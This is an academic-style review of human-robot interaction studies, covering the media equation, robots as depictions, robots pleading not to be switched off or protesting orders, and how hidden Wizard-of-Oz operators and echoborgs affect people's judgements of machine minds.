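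The best-known test concerned politeness. People usually rate an interviewer more kindly when that interviewer asks for the rating than when someone else does. In 1994 Nass and colleagues tested whether students would treat a desktop computer the same way. The computer taught each student 20 facts about American culture, then set and marked a 12-question test and praised its own teaching. It had no voice or face, and it called itself "this computer". Ten students then evaluated it on the same machine and ten on an identical machine in another room. The first group gave it an average score of 5.6 and the second 4.5.

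Heyselaar repeated the experiment with 132 people, following the original scripts, and both groups gave the computer 5.7. The original difference was very large, and the new sample was big enough to probably detect a much smaller one, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the change. Heyselaar points out that people used to cloud services might assume the second computer would pass their answers to the first, and so be polite on both. The scores are consistent with this, since both new groups rated the computer as highly as the polite group did in 1994. Politeness is also only one of many habits that Nass and colleagues studied.

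Heyselaar thinks it more likely that the novelty has worn off. In the early 1990s hardly anyone had used a computer that commented on their work, and people may respond socially only to technology that is new to them. The replication did not test this, because everyone used the same kind of ordinary desktop. If Heyselaar is right, the media equation needs more than a small correction, because an evolved reflex should not disappear in thirty years, and Reeves and Nass had said that experience would make no difference. It would also mean that Wizard-of-Oz studies measure social responses when they are strongest, since most participants have never talked to a robot.

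### Playing along with a character

Clark and Fischer ask why people chat with robots as if the robots were people or pets, even though they know the robots are machines. They argue that a robot is a depiction, like a statue, a play or a ventriloquist's dummy, and that people have a lifetime of practice with depictions.

A depiction has three layers. Michelangelo's *David* is a block of marble over five metres tall. Part of that marble has the shape of a man, which is the statue proper, and viewers use the statue to imagine the biblical David about to fight Goliath. A visitor can point at it and say "that is marble" or "that is David" without contradiction. A robot likewise consists of metal and plastic, some of which serves as a prop that depicts a character. Viewers of the statue imagine David in a distant valley, but people imagine the character of a robot or hand puppet as present in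 the room, where they can talk to it.

According to Clark and Fischer, people engage with the scene in a depiction while appreciating that somebody has made it. The audience at *Hamlet* is horrified when Hamlet kills Polonius but knows that the actor is unharmed.

Their opening example is a robot called Smooth, which carried glasses of water to three Danish adults. One of them, whom they call Beth, took a glass, and when the robot said "Cheers!" she raised it and answered "Cheers". She ignored the fact that Smooth had no arms and could not have joined in a toast. A moment later she talked about the robot to her companions in Danish, a language it hadn't used, which would have been rude in front of a real guest. Her companions never spoke to it.

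Clark and Fischer's main argument against the media equation is that people respond to robots unevenly. If everyone responded automatically, everyone should return a robot's greeting. In Kahn's closet study, 97% of the children returned Robovie's greeting and shook its hand. When Smooth greeted people in the lobby of a concert hall, 78% answered, and when a robotic wheelchair greeted people in a laboratory, only 40% did. Sony's robot dog Aibo opened one session by asking people how they were. Some said they were fine and asked it the same question, but one paused for two seconds and said, "Go straight."

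The argument is stronger against the word "all" than against "automatically". A wheelchair offers fewer social cues than a humanoid robot, so Reeves and Nass could have expected it to get fewer replies. People can also suppress an impulse to say hello. Clark and Fischer accept that some of the process is automatic, since nobody who speaks English can hear "How are you?" as mere noise, but they deny that the reply is automatic.

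Clark and Fischer also use depiction to explain why people have real feelings about robots they know are machines. In an experiment they cite, 150 women watched a five-minute clip from the film *Steel Magnolias*, in which a mother grieves for her daughter, and about a fifth of them cried. They were sad for the mother, not for Sally Field, the actress who played her. People who watched a video of somebody choking and punching the robot dinosaur Pleo were more aroused, and reported more pity for it, than people who saw somebody stroke it. On Clark and Fischer's account, they pitied the dinosaur that Pleo depicts. Similarly, on an online forum, one owner of the robot dog Aibo called it a pal and another counted it as family, though 75% of the postings also used words such as "toy", "battery" or "computer".

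Clark and Fischer apply the same idea to Kahn's interviews. Most of the children said that Robovie had feelings, and 89% said that a person could sell it. Clark and Fischer consider these answers consistent because the name "Robovie" can refer to the character, which has feelings, or to the machine, which can be sold. They see no need for the new category of being that Kahn and colleagues proposed to explain such answers.

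This explanation would fit almost any set of answers, because a yes can be put down to the child thinking of the character and a no to the child thinking of the machine. To test it, researchers would need another way to tell which one the child had in mind. Severson made the best attempt, and the result counts against Clark and Fischer, since the children did not think they were pretending about Pleo. Clark and Fischer could answer that people can keep the layers apart in practice long before they can answer questions about them, and that children take years to understand films and television fully. They say that what children understand about robots at each age is an open question.

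The journal published Clark and Fischer's article together with 29 commentaries. In *The now and future of social robots as depictions*, Malle and Zhao (2023) object that Clark and Fischer sometimes claim that robots are depictions and sometimes that people think of them as depictions. Whoever wrote Robovie's lines created a character, but only evidence about the nine-year-old can show whether the child took Robovie for one. Other commentators replied that people in a room with a robot treat it as an actual social agent, or that ordinary anthropomorphism explains their behaviour without any special process for depictions.

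Carroll (2023), in *When Pinocchio becomes a real boy*, argues that social robots blur the line between character and prop. A puppet can do nothing without a puppeteer, so the line is clear. But a robot that plays football moves a real ball, as Clark and Fischer acknowledge, and people have less to imagine as the technology improves.

Another commentary, *Who's there*, argues that people also depict social roles, and that depiction therefore cannot be what sets robots apart. An anecdote in Clark and Fischer's article suggests a reply. Clark once called a hotel in California, and the woman who answered turned out to be in South Dakota, near where Clark had grown up. She stopped acting as a booking agent for a few minutes to chat about it, then went back to her job. She could drop the role because she was a person with a life outside it, and few robots could have done the same. Clark and Fischer's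 response to the commentaries, *On depicting social agents* (2023), covers anthropomorphism and the realism of robots, among other issues.

An experiment could help decide whether people respond to machines automatically or are engaging in make-believe. Reeves and Nass said that deliberately treating a machine as human is hard to keep up when people are tired or distracted, whereas an automatic response needs no effort. So having to remember a long number while a robot pleaded with them should weaken participants' social responses if they were pretending, but not if the responses were automatic. None of the robot studies below included such a test, and most of their results fit both explanations.

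### A robot that asks to stay on

Switching off a robot is a useful case because people switch off devices every day but never each other. In a 2007 study by Christoph Bartneck and colleagues, participants played a cooperative game with a robot and then had to switch it off. Horstmann and colleagues report that participants hesitated three times as long if the robot had made intelligent and agreeable suggestions during the game. Bartneck and colleagues took the hesitation as a sign that the robot seemed alive, since switching off a lifeless thing would not matter.

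Horstmann and colleagues tested whether a robot's friendliness and its protests would have the same effect. Their 85 participants, nearly all students and about 23 years old on average, interacted with the small humanoid robot Nao. The instructor told them that the study would improve the robot's algorithm, then left, supposedly to check a computer one floor up, out of sight and hearing of the session. In fact, the instructor operated Nao from another room, choosing its scripted replies.

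Each participant planned a week's activities with Nao and then answered its questions about their preferences, which took about ten minutes in all. With half of the participants, Nao was friendly, talked about itself and made jokes. When someone preferred pizza to pasta, it said, "One time I ate a pizza as big as me." With the others, it was polite but machine-like and said, "You prefer pizza. This worked well. Let us continue."

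A voice from the loudspeakers then announced that the data needed time to save, and added, "If you would like to, you can switch off the robot." Nobody had mentioned this possibility, though the instructor had pointed out the button along with other functions. Nao stayed silent with half of the participants, but with the others it cried, "No! Please do not switch me off!" and said it was scared that it would stay dark.

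After the plea, 13 of 43 people left Nao on, compared with 1 of 42 when it was silent, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. Whether the earlier conversation had been friendly or machine-like did not significantly affect this choice. Kahn's closet study had no comparison with a silent robot, because every child heard the robot protest. This study shows that a few seconds of pleading can change what adults do, though 30 of the 43 people who heard the plea still switched the robot off.

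Horstmann and colleagues also measured how long the people who pressed the button waited after the announcement or plea ended.

| Average hesitation | Robot pleaded | Robot stayed silent |
|---|---|---|
| After a friendly conversation | 6.2 seconds | 5.1 seconds |
| After a machine-like conversation | 14.4 seconds | 4.3 seconds |

People waited more than twice as long to switch off a pleading robot when it had shown no feelings before the plea than when it had been friendly. The researchers had predicted the longest wait for the friendly robot that pleaded. That robot should have been the hardest to switch off if friendliness makes people see more of a mind in a robot and seeing a mind makes them reluctant to harm it.

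Horstmann and colleagues suggest that these participants were puzzled because the outburst contradicted their impression of Nao as a machine, and they needed time to make sense of it. On this account, participants who had heard Nao talk about things like its birthday had less to explain. This is plausible, though Horstmann and colleagues thought of it after seeing the result. Some participants may instead have waited to hear what the robot would say next, especially as the effect appeared only among people who were keen on technology or had few negative feelings about robots. Times within the machine-like group also had a standard deviation (15.4 seconds) larger than their average, so a few very long pauses may account for much of the difference. Hesitation is a poor measure of concern if surprise lengthens it just as much.

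The reasons that people gave for leaving Nao on are more informative. Of the 14 who did so, eight said that they felt sorry for it because it was afraid, and six said that they did not want to act against its will. One wrote that a good person does not want to put "anything or anyone" in a position to feel fear. Others gave reasons that had nothing to do with Nao's feelings. Three said that they had a free choice, two were curious whether the robot would go on talking, two were afraid of doing something wrong, and one was surprised. (Some people gave more than one reason.)

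The most common reasons support the first view if taken literally, because someone who leaves a robot on so that it will not be afraid has attributed fear to it. But a person absorbed in a film would also say "I felt sorry for her" about a character. Horstmann and colleagues could have looked further into this, since they gave participants questionnaires about how alive, humanlike and likeable Nao seemed, but they used only the one on likeability. People liked the friendly Nao more, and those who liked Nao more reported slightly more stress after the decision but did not hesitate longer. A friendlier robot may therefore have made the decision more unpleasant without changing what people did.

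### The red tower

Briggs and Scheutz gave people a stronger reason to override a robot's protest. Their participants, all students at Tufts University, believed they were testing how well a robot followed spoken commands. There were three towers of cans, one red, one yellow and one blue. Each participant had to get the robot to knock down at least one tower, and the instructions said that the more cans fell, the better the test.

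Before the task began, the experimenter briefly left the room, and Nao placed the last can on the red tower. It raised both arms, said "Yay! I did it!" and told the participant that it had spent a long time building the tower and was very proud. The experimenter came back, set Nao down in the middle of the room and left again, this time to operate it.

In one version Nao obeyed every command. In the other it protested when the participant told it to knock down the red tower, and its protests grew stronger with each repetition:

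- At the first command it answered that it had just built the tower.
- At the second it said that it had worked really hard on it.
- At the third it said "Please, no!", knelt, put its head in its hand and sobbed.
- At the fourth it walked slowly towards the tower with its head down, then knelt and sobbed again.

All ten participants knocked down the red tower when Nao obeyed, and six of ten did so when it protested. Briggs and Scheutz report a p-value of .043 for this difference, just under the usual threshold of .05. But they used a one-sided test, which ignores the possibility that a protest makes people more likely to knock down the tower. The two-sided value is about .087, which would not normally count as significant.

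The protest had a much clearer effect on people's feelings. On average, they rated their comfort in giving the order at 5.0 out of 9, compared with 8.5 when Nao obeyed. Eight of the ten turned to another tower after some protest, and the other two had left the red tower until last. Some people tried to bargain. One offered to help rebuild the tower, even though the instruction sheet listed only four commands Nao could understand.

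People who heard the protest also rated Nao's comprehension higher, at 7.9 out of 9, compared with 4.1 among those it obeyed. They evidently took an objection as a sign of understanding, which is evidence for the first view, at least for thinking rather than feeling.

To find out why some people gave in, Briggs and Scheutz ran a second experiment in which Nao protested to all 13 participants. Their paper gives two different counts. According to the results section, eight people spared the tower, but the discussion says six knocked it down, which would mean only seven spared it. The average ratings fit the first count. For example, those who spared the tower gave the robot an average of 7.88 for cooperation, which is possible with whole-number ratings from eight people but not from seven.

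The people who knocked the tower down were more inclined to think that somebody was operating the robot by remote control. They averaged 3.0 on a scale from 1 (remotely controlled) to 9 (autonomous), while those who spared the tower averaged 6.1. This is consistent with people giving in to a protest when they believe it is the robot's own. But participants answered after the event, so some may have been excusing what they had just done. The other questions about agency, such as whether the robot seemed more like a person or a computer, did not separate the two groups.

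A third experiment further weakens the connection between believing a robot is autonomous and sparing the tower. One Nao built the tower, and another, which had watched and celebrated, received the order to knock it down and protested on the builder's behalf. The 14 participants rated this robot as more autonomous than participants in the second experiment had rated theirs (7.2 against 4.9). Briggs and Scheutz suggest that people may have found it hard to believe that one person was operating two robots. If belief in the robot's autonomy protected the tower, more people should have spared it, but only seven did. Afterwards, one participant regretted knocking the tower down because it had made the robot cry. Another wished they had knocked it down first, so they could watch the robot's mood while the other towers fell.

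### Changing the robot's body and voice

Two follow-ups tested whether the protest's effect depended on a humanlike body or a voice. In *Actions Speak Louder Than Looks*, Briggs, Gessell and colleagues replaced the protesting Nao with an iRobot Create, a wheeled robot without a humanoid body, for 14 of their 27 participants. Eleven of the 14 knocked down the tower, as did nine of the 13 who gave their orders to a Nao. The difference was not significant, and participants attributed about equal agency to the two robots.

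This only appears to conflict with the study by Carlson and colleagues, in which people sympathised more with a robot than with a laptop that used the same script. The laptop in that study could not hide its face, whereas both robots here spoke and objected. Briggs, in *Overselling*, suggests that a robot's appearance sets people's expectations and its behaviour then determines whether it meets them. However, groups of 13 and 14 are too small to rule out a fairly large effect of appearance.

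In this follow-up's questionnaires, people who spared the tower agreed less than the others that the robot was supposed to knock it down (3.9 against 7.7 on a nine-point scale), but the two groups did not differ in how much agency they saw in the robot. Some people credited the robot with feelings and still thought it ought to obey. When Briggs and colleagues asked those who had spared the tower why, five of the six who answered mentioned guilt, unease or the robot's distress. The sixth had concluded that the robot would never knock it down, so sparing the tower was not always a sign of sympathy.

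In *When Robots Object*, Briggs, McConnell and Scheutz replaced Nao's voice with text for half of their 42 participants. The words appeared on a laptop screen after a beep, with a crying emoticon in place of the sobs. Ten of these 21 people knocked down the tower, compared with 13 of the 21 who heard Nao speak, a difference that could easily be due to chance. After a further statistical analysis, Briggs and colleagues concluded that speech probably makes people slightly more hesitant, although their counts show that more people spared the tower after a written protest. The safest conclusion is that a written protest can work too, so a voice is not essential. Participants' stated reasons differed more than their behaviour. Of those who spared the speaking robot's tower and explained why, most mentioned its emotional display, while ten of the 11 who spared the tower after reading the robot's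 words mentioned its reluctance.

| What the participant met | Spared the red tower |
|---|---|
| Builder robot that obeyed | 0 of 10 |
| Builder robot that protested, experiment 1 | 4 of 10 |
| Builder robot that protested, experiment 2 | 8 of 13 (7 by the discussion's count) |
| Second Nao protesting for the builder, experiment 3 | 7 of 14 |
| Second Nao protesting for the builder, appearance follow-up | 4 of 13 |
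| Wheeled robot protesting for the builder | 3 of 14 |
| Builder robot protesting aloud, voice follow-up | 8 of 21 |
| Builder robot protesting in writing | 11 of 21 |

Across the experiments, about 45 of the 106 people who met a protesting robot spared the tower. This makes it more believable that protests have an effect than the first experiment does alone, but only ten people met a robot that did not protest, all in the first experiment. The table also shows how much results vary in groups of this size. When a builder robot protested aloud, 38% of participants spared its tower in one experiment and 62% did in another with almost the same script, so differences between conditions would have to be larger than that to mean much.

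### Electric shocks for a robot and for a virtual woman

In the 1960s the psychologist Stanley Milgram told volunteers to give a man an increasingly strong electric shock each time he made a mistake in a memory test. The man was an actor and the shocks were fake. Bartneck and colleagues repeated the procedure with a robot in the actor's place. According to Horstmann and colleagues, every participant went to the maximum of 450 volts, compared with 40% in the corresponding version of Milgram's experiment, but the participants in the robot study were uncomfortable and showed compassion for the robot.

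The fact that everyone obeyed suggests that they gave the robot's suffering less weight than a man's, but it doesn't show that they all thought the robot felt nothing. Many of Milgram's volunteers obeyed too, even though they believed they were hurting a human being.

Slater, Antley and colleagues (2006), in *A Virtual Reprise of the Stanley Milgram Obedience Experiments*, went further by using a victim whom everybody knew to be unreal. Their 34 participants sat in a virtual-reality room in front of a fake shock machine and read out word puzzles to a computer-generated woman. She gave the wrong answer, or none, 20 times, and each time the participant was supposed to turn up the voltage and press a button. For 23 participants, she stayed visible behind a window. She showed growing discomfort, protested that she had never agreed to this, and shouted "Stop the experiment!" After the second-to-last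 shock, her head slumped forward. The other 11 participants saw her only during a brief introduction. She then sent them her answers as text and never protested.

All 11 people in the text group gave every shock. In the visible group, 17 of the 23 did, and the other six stopped early, three of them just before the last shock, when she seemed to be unconscious. Twelve people in the visible group said they had wanted to stop, compared with one in the text group. Five of those twelve knew Milgram's work well, but this knowledge did not significantly predict who wanted to stop. The average heart rate in the visible group rose from 70 beats a minute at rest to 78 by the end, while heart rates in the text group rose at the start and then fell back.

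The most telling behaviour came when the woman did not answer the second-to-last question, which counted as a mistake under the rules. People in the text group waited a median of 7 seconds before saying "Incorrect", compared with 23 seconds for people who could see her. Eight of them read the question out again, as if to give her another chance, which nobody in the text group did. Two participants had been stressing the right answers as they read, and later admitted they were trying to help her.

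Slater and colleagues acknowledge that they changed two things, since the woman in the text group was both hidden and uncomplaining. Written protests alone might have had some effect, as they did in the tower follow-up. But their main result doesn't depend on separating the two changes. People who were sure the woman wasn't real delayed her shocks, tried to help her and in some cases refused to go on.

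Slater and colleagues explain this by saying that participants knew explicitly that nobody was in pain, but everything they saw and heard gave them implicit knowledge that they were hurting someone. This is close to the media equation, as is one participant's remark that she had to keep reminding herself that the woman was not real. If she had been pretending, she should have needed effort to keep up the pretense. Others, however, said their discomfort came from asking themselves "what if it were real?", which sounds more like the imagination that Clark and Fischer describe. Each theory may be right about different people, or about the same person at different moments.

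### What behaviour alone can show

Briggs and Scheutz's four senses of "believable" help clarify what these results show. Somebody who spares the tower or leaves Nao on has usually responded socially, acting as they would towards a creature with feelings. But even this is uncertain without knowing the person's reasons. One participant spared the tower because the robot seemed unable to knock it down, and two left Nao on to see what it would do next.

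People's feelings don't always match their actions. In the protest experiments, Briggs and Scheutz found no significant difference in discomfort between participants who knocked the tower down and those who spared it, and Bartneck's participants felt uneasy but still gave the robot every shock. The participant who regretted making the robot cry had also recognised the emotion it displayed, but people can recognise emotions in cartoon characters too.

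None of this behaviour shows whether people think the robot is really distressed. Slater's participants helped a woman they knew did not exist, so people can act kindly without believing that anyone is suffering. They can also act harshly while believing that someone is, as Milgram's participants did when they gave shocks to a man they thought was in pain. This undercuts Bartneck and colleagues' inference that people who hesitated saw the robot as alive. For the same reason, children's hugs don't establish that they thought Robovie had feelings. But this doesn't show that those children were wrong or insincere when they said it did, because evidence that people can respond without belief doesn't show how often they do.

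Behaviour could say more about belief if researchers kept the robot's pleas exactly the same and changed only what participants believed about the robot.

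## The view that people are responding to the hidden operator

When students in Kahn's blame study argued with Robovie about the score, a hidden human operator followed the argument and chose Robovie's replies. The two explanations so far both treat the students as responding to the robot, but differ over whether the students believed it had a mind. On another view, the students were unknowingly arguing with the operator.

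Astrid Weiss, who studies how people experience robots, made this criticism in 2010, and Riek reported it two years later. Nasir, Oppliger and colleagues (2022), in *Questioning Wizard of Oz*, describe it as a doubt about the assumption that findings from "a human-human interaction via a robot" also hold when no human is behind the robot. Weiss did not oppose the method itself. Weiss, Bernhaupt and colleagues (2009), in *User experience evaluation with a Wizard of Oz approach*, had discussed how to use it to evaluate robots, since such evaluations are expensive and ideally need a fully working machine.

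The criticism includes a claim about what happens in the laboratory and another about what researchers can infer from it. The second matters more in practice. If children rated Robovie highly because of the operator's understanding, researchers can infer little from those ratings about how children would see a robot without an operator.

### What the operator adds to the script

The script supplies the robot's words, but the operator has to work out which ones fit. In one of the vacuum-cleaner sessions that Porcheron and colleagues filmed, the researcher told the robot to "clean in front of you", and it replied that it would clean "in front of me", words the operator had typed. Even to change "you" to "me", the operator had to know whom the researcher was addressing and which patch of floor the researcher meant. Robovie's operator likewise had a line ready for students who held up their scorecards,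 but first had to see the card and recognise it as an objection.

Operators also judge when to speak. In everyday conversation, people often reply within about a fifth of a second. An operator who has to find a button is slower, but can usually tell whether someone has finished speaking or is only thinking. For example, the participant who told the vacuum cleaner to move forward first said "erm" and then fell silent for 3.8 seconds. A program that treated every long silence as the end of a turn would have replied too early.

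When a conversation goes wrong, the operator can help with what linguists call repair, for example by having the vacuum cleaner ask where to clean. Just before the researcher told the robot to "clean in front of you", it had stalled near its dock, and the researcher had remarked that it seemed to be having a problem. The operator typed "I have a problem", and the robot said it aloud. One researcher was answering another through the robot, though the participant could take the reply for an automatic fault report.

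Operators also bring their own manners to the conversation. In *Users and Wizards in Conversations*, Miniota, Torubarova and Pereira (2026) interviewed people who had operated a talking robot. Two operators said they had felt rude when they interrupted somebody. Another found that building rapport with a withdrawn or defensive participant was largely up to the operator.

A published script shows readers almost none of the operator's behaviour. Schlögl, Doherty and Luz compared three studies in *Managing Consistency in Wizard of Oz Studies* and found that this behaviour can differ significantly between operators, possibly enough to change what participants experience.

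### Whether the participant is mistaken

One can argue that a participant who says "it understood me" after a Wizard-of-Oz session is partly right. The replies made sense because a person had understood the question, and the participant correctly inferred from them that something understood. The mistake was attributing that understanding to the machine. Someone who hears a pianist hidden inside a mechanical piano and admires how well the machine plays makes a similar mistake.

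Porcheron and colleagues come close to this argument. They draw a session as the participant sees it, with only the participant, the researcher and the robot, and then redraw it to include the operator, whom the participant instructs "indirectly". However, they are explaining how researchers run a study and conclude nothing about attributions of mind.

The argument fits the students who accused Robovie of lying well. The research team had decided in advance to give them a false score, and the operator delivered it. The students were right that somebody was knowingly deceiving them, though they blamed the robot.

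The hidden-operator view explains attributions of feelings poorly. When Robovie said it was scared of the closet, the fear was only a line in the script, and nobody felt it. The operator did understand what the children were saying, so a child who thought Robovie was intelligent was responding to something real, while a child who thought it was frightened was not. The operator gives the robot some real agency but no experience, so this view is more relevant to blame than to moral standing.

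Even for intelligence, the argument works only if the participant's judgement depends on the operator's understanding. If a child would have found Robovie just as clever when it was playing a recording, the child was right only by luck, like someone who reads the correct time from a stopped clock. Whether the argument holds is therefore a factual question about how much people's ratings change with what the operator understands.

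### Choosing among fixed lines

Defenders of the method can reply that, as Riek found, most operators can't make the robot say whatever they like. If every participant hears the same lines, the operator's personality can't show much.

This reply is a good defence of comparisons within a study. In the experiment by Horstmann and colleagues, the same operator ran the Nao that pleaded and the Nao that stayed silent, so the operator's general skill can't explain why more people left the robot on after a plea. The reply also applies when every participant hears the same speech, such as Robovie's protest at the closet. The children who heard Reinecke's stories credited a robot with agency although there was no operator, so hidden people can't be the whole explanation.

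But operators with a restricted set of replies still choose which one to give, and that choice can show understanding, just as a tourist with a phrasebook can show that they have understood a question by pointing to the right sentence. The restrictions usually limit what operators can say, not what they can understand.

Miniota and colleagues tested how much this matters. Their robot, Furhat, is a head with a face projected onto a mask. Each of 25 users had three five-minute conversations with it about ethical dilemmas, such as whether courts should use robot judges. One of five operators ran all three of a user's conversations, with different controls each time. All five operators had some experience of performing, for example in theatre or stand-up comedy.

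In the most limited version, the operator watched a video of the user, read an automatic transcript of what they said and clicked buttons to make the robot say prepared lines. Operators could also type a reply, but the researchers told them to avoid long delays. Another version let the operator hear the user live but kept the same buttons and the same kind of synthetic voice. In the last version, the operator wore a virtual-reality headset and spoke freely in their own voice, while the robot copied their face and head movements.

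| | Buttons, transcript only | Buttons, live sound | Headset, own voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average pause before the robot replied | 6.7 seconds | 2.7 seconds | 2.3 seconds |
| Time the user spent talking | 93 seconds | 106 seconds | 123 seconds |
| Rating for understanding messages | 2.58 | 3.28 | 4.08 |
| Rating for understanding emotions | 1.96 | 2.69 | 3.54 |
| Rating for intelligence | 3.16 | 3.61 | 3.95 |

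The headset system received the highest ratings, but it changed the voice, the wording and the face all at once. When users were asked afterwards whether a human could have been controlling any of the systems, 42% named this one, and about half of those mentioned the voice.

The comparison between the two sets of buttons is more useful, because the prepared lines were the same and the main change was that the operator could hear. With that change, users thought the robot was more intelligent, liked it more and felt that it understood them better. This is a serious problem for the reply about fixed lines, because the robot's ratings rose when a hidden person got better information.

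This doesn't show that users were detecting human understanding. Operators complained that the transcripts contained mistakes and made it hard to time their replies, and users most often mentioned speed when describing how the systems differed. Much of the improvement may have come from cutting four seconds off each pause, which a fast program could also do. The researchers also told users that a different system was running the robot each time, which encouraged them to look for differences. Every version had an operator, so the results can't show how a robot without one would have done.

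### Taking the operator away

In *Wizard of Oz vs autonomous*, Tozadore, Pinto and colleagues (2017) introduced one group of children to a robot controlled by an operator and another group to an autonomous one. At the end, the researchers told the first group about the operator and asked them to rate the robot again. According to Nasir and colleagues, the children now thought it was less intelligent.

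One would expect this drop in ratings if the children had noticed real intelligence and, once they learned about the operator, credited it to that person. But the robot did nothing new between the two ratings, so the drop reflects what the children had learned, not who had been in control. They may also have guessed that adults who reveal a trick and then repeat a question want a different answer.

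Measuring the operator's contribution requires comparing the two groups before the researchers revealed anything. Even that comparison is hard to interpret, because an autonomous robot may respond more slowly or misunderstand more often, and children could rate it lower for those faults alone. The children in the two groups may also differ. In *The effect of a semi autonomous robot on children*, each of 14 children played with a robot that was sometimes autonomous and sometimes under remote control, which avoids that last problem. The researchers looked at which the children preferred, but a child can prefer one game without seeing more of a mind in the robot.

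### A person who speaks a program's words

In the reverse arrangement, a machine generates the words and a person speaks them. Corti and Gillespie (2015), in *A truly human interface*, call this an echoborg. The person wears a hidden earpiece and repeats a chatbot's words a fraction of a second behind. With practice, this is easy enough for the speaker to add suitable gestures, such as shaking their head on the word "no".

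The idea comes from Stanley Milgram, who in the late 1970s had people speak words that someone else gave them. In one trial he fed answers to children of 11 and 12 while teachers interviewed them. None of the teachers noticed that the children were not speaking for themselves.

In Corti and Gillespie's first experiment, 41 people typed questions to a human and to the chatbot Cleverbot for ten minutes, then said which was which. Of these, 21 read the answers on a screen, and 20 heard them from two women sitting opposite, one repeating the human's words and the other the chatbot's. All 21 in the screen group and 18 in the other group identified the human correctly. Participants also rated how human-like each of the two had seemed, from 1 to 10.

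| Average rating | Words on a screen | Words from a person |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot's words | 2.14 | 4.05 |
| Human's words | 8.76 | 8.15 |

A human body nearly doubled the chatbot's rating but did not raise the human's. The source of the words made a much larger difference, of 6.6 points on the screen and 4.1 in person. This is good evidence that what an operator supplies matters, since people who saw no face still rated the human's words 8.76. The task probably exaggerated the gap, because participants knew that one of the two was a machine and were trying to identify it. Cleverbot was also easy to identify. In 2015 only a person could hold a convincing conversation, so the experiment could not separate the effect of good conversation from that of human conversation. That distinction matters more now that language models can run a robot or chatbot.

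The other two experiments tested who people thought they were talking to. In one, Corti and Gillespie told 58 people that their partner would either pass on a chatbot's words or pretend to be a chatbot. The words always came from the chatbot Cleverbot. Of the 28 people who sat opposite a person, 22 thought their partner was pretending to be a chatbot, compared with 11 of the 30 who read the replies on a screen.

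In the last experiment, 41 people expected an ordinary chat with another participant. Fourteen of the 21 who used a screen said afterwards they felt they had spoken to a computer program, compared with three of the 20 who met a person. Most of the others who met a person thought she was acting or following a script. The group that met her rated her no more human-like than the screen group rated their partner (2.70 against 2.95 out of 10), and felt less comfortable (3.44 against 5.52).

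People evidently assume that the words coming from a body are its own, even when those words are very odd. This may help explain why participants in Wizard-of-Oz studies overlook the operator. When a robot talks, they may naturally assume that it is also doing the thinking.

*The Body That Speaks* (Gillespie and Corti, 2016) sorts such arrangements by type of body (mechanical, virtual or human) and by whether a human or a program supplies the speech. Most Wizard-of-Oz robots have a mechanical body and at least some human control over their speech, whereas an echoborg is a person who speaks a program's words. Comparing an echoborg with a chatbot on a screen isolates the effect of the body, because the program is the same. Comparing a person who repeats another human's words with one who repeats a program's isolates the effect of the source of the words. *The multimodal EchoBorg* (Falcone,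 Kolkmeier and colleagues) extended the method by having the program choose the person's gestures as well, and compared the result with a virtual human.

Corti and Gillespie's echoborgs still needed some human understanding. In the two later experiments, speech recognition was too slow and inaccurate, so a researcher listened to each participant and typed their words into the chatbot, shortening long speeches. Although the chatbot chose the replies, a person was still doing the listening, which is the part of the operator's job that made such a difference to Miniota's users.

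Some of the apparent understanding in a Wizard-of-Oz conversation may come from the participant rather than the robot or the operator. A robot can seem to understand more than it does because the person talking to it keeps rephrasing things and filling gaps. Corti and Gillespie (2016), in *Co-constructing intersubjectivity with artificial conversational agents*, counted how often people tried to clear up misunderstandings with Cleverbot. People did this less often when its words appeared on a screen than when a person spoke them, and less often when they knew that a program had produced the words.

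### What would confirm or refute this view

The most direct test is to replace the operator with a program and keep the robot, its voice and its lines the same, while participants believe in both cases that the robot is autonomous. In the earlier notation, this measures R(person, machine) − R(machine, machine). If the ratings are much the same, the operator's presence does not explain them. If they fall, the operator was contributing something, but it could have been understanding or merely speed and accuracy.

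If the program in any such test made the robot behave exactly as the operator had, participants would have nothing different to respond to, and their ratings could differ only by chance. So this view makes sense only as a claim that people respond to the understanding an operator supplies, not that they somehow sense a human presence behind the machine. A good enough program might supply that understanding too.

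To test whether people respond to the operator's understanding, researchers could record the robot's side of an operated session and play it to a new participant. A person would still have chosen the words, but not in response to this participant. The replies would soon stop making sense in a long conversation, so the test would work best in short, predictable scenes like the one at the closet. If people rated the live robot no higher than the recording, they would not be responding to the operator's understanding, and the argument that they are partly right would fail.

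If the live robot did score higher, the next step would be to test an autonomous robot that could follow the conversation equally well. If the autonomous robot scored as high as the operated one, the original results would also apply to machines that work alone, although Weiss would still be right that the original sessions took place between two people. If it scored lower, researchers would need to find out what else the operator contributed before using those results to predict how people will see an autonomous robot.

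## Does it matter whether people think a person is in control?

Replacing an operator with a program nearly always changes how a robot behaves, so a difference in people's ratings may come from the behaviour alone. Researchers can avoid this by keeping the behaviour the same and changing only whether participants believe a person or a program is producing it. In the earlier notation, this measures R(person, machine) − R(person, person), or R(machine, machine) − R(machine, person) if the robot runs on its own.

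If people respond to a mind they see in the robot, then learning that a person chooses its words should make them credit the robot itself with less of a mind, and so pity it less, blame it less and care less about how others treat it. The social-response view predicts little change, because "hello" is the same social cue whoever sends it, and audiences enjoy a ventriloquist's dummy even with the ventriloquist in full view. The hidden-operator view also predicts little change, because the operator understands what people say whether or not people know the operator is there. These experiments therefore mainly test the view that people respond to a mind they see in the robot. If responses stay the same, the experiments can't show whether social habits or the operator's understanding produced them.

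### Buttons that did nothing

Somanader, Saylor and Levin (2011), in *Remote control and children's understanding of robots*, showed 66 children aged four and five Sparky, a metal robot on wheels. It turned towards a ball, rolled up to it, hit it and backed away, then did the same with a second ball. Half the children just watched. The others saw an experimenter press a red or a green button before each trip, apparently making Sparky hit the ball of that colour. The buttons did nothing, and in both groups a second experimenter drove the robot from the next room, watching through a two-way mirror. The two groups therefore saw the same movements and differed only in where they thought the movements came from.

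Children who saw no buttons said yes to 59% of the questions about whether Sparky could see, think, remember and count, compared with 40% for those who saw the buttons. The difference was clearest for seeing and remembering. The buttons made no significant difference to whether children thought Sparky was alive, got hungry or had a mother, which most of them doubted anyway.

This is what the first view predicts, at least for agency. But the children may have been working out what Sparky needed to do the task. A robot needs some way of seeing a ball to find it on its own, but not if somebody is steering it. A child can reason this way without thinking of Sparky as someone. Somanader and colleagues did not ask about sadness or fear, where this kind of reasoning would not have helped. About 30% of the children also answered wrongly when the experimenter asked whether Sparky had moved by himself,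 so the averages may understate how much the belief matters to children who hold it.

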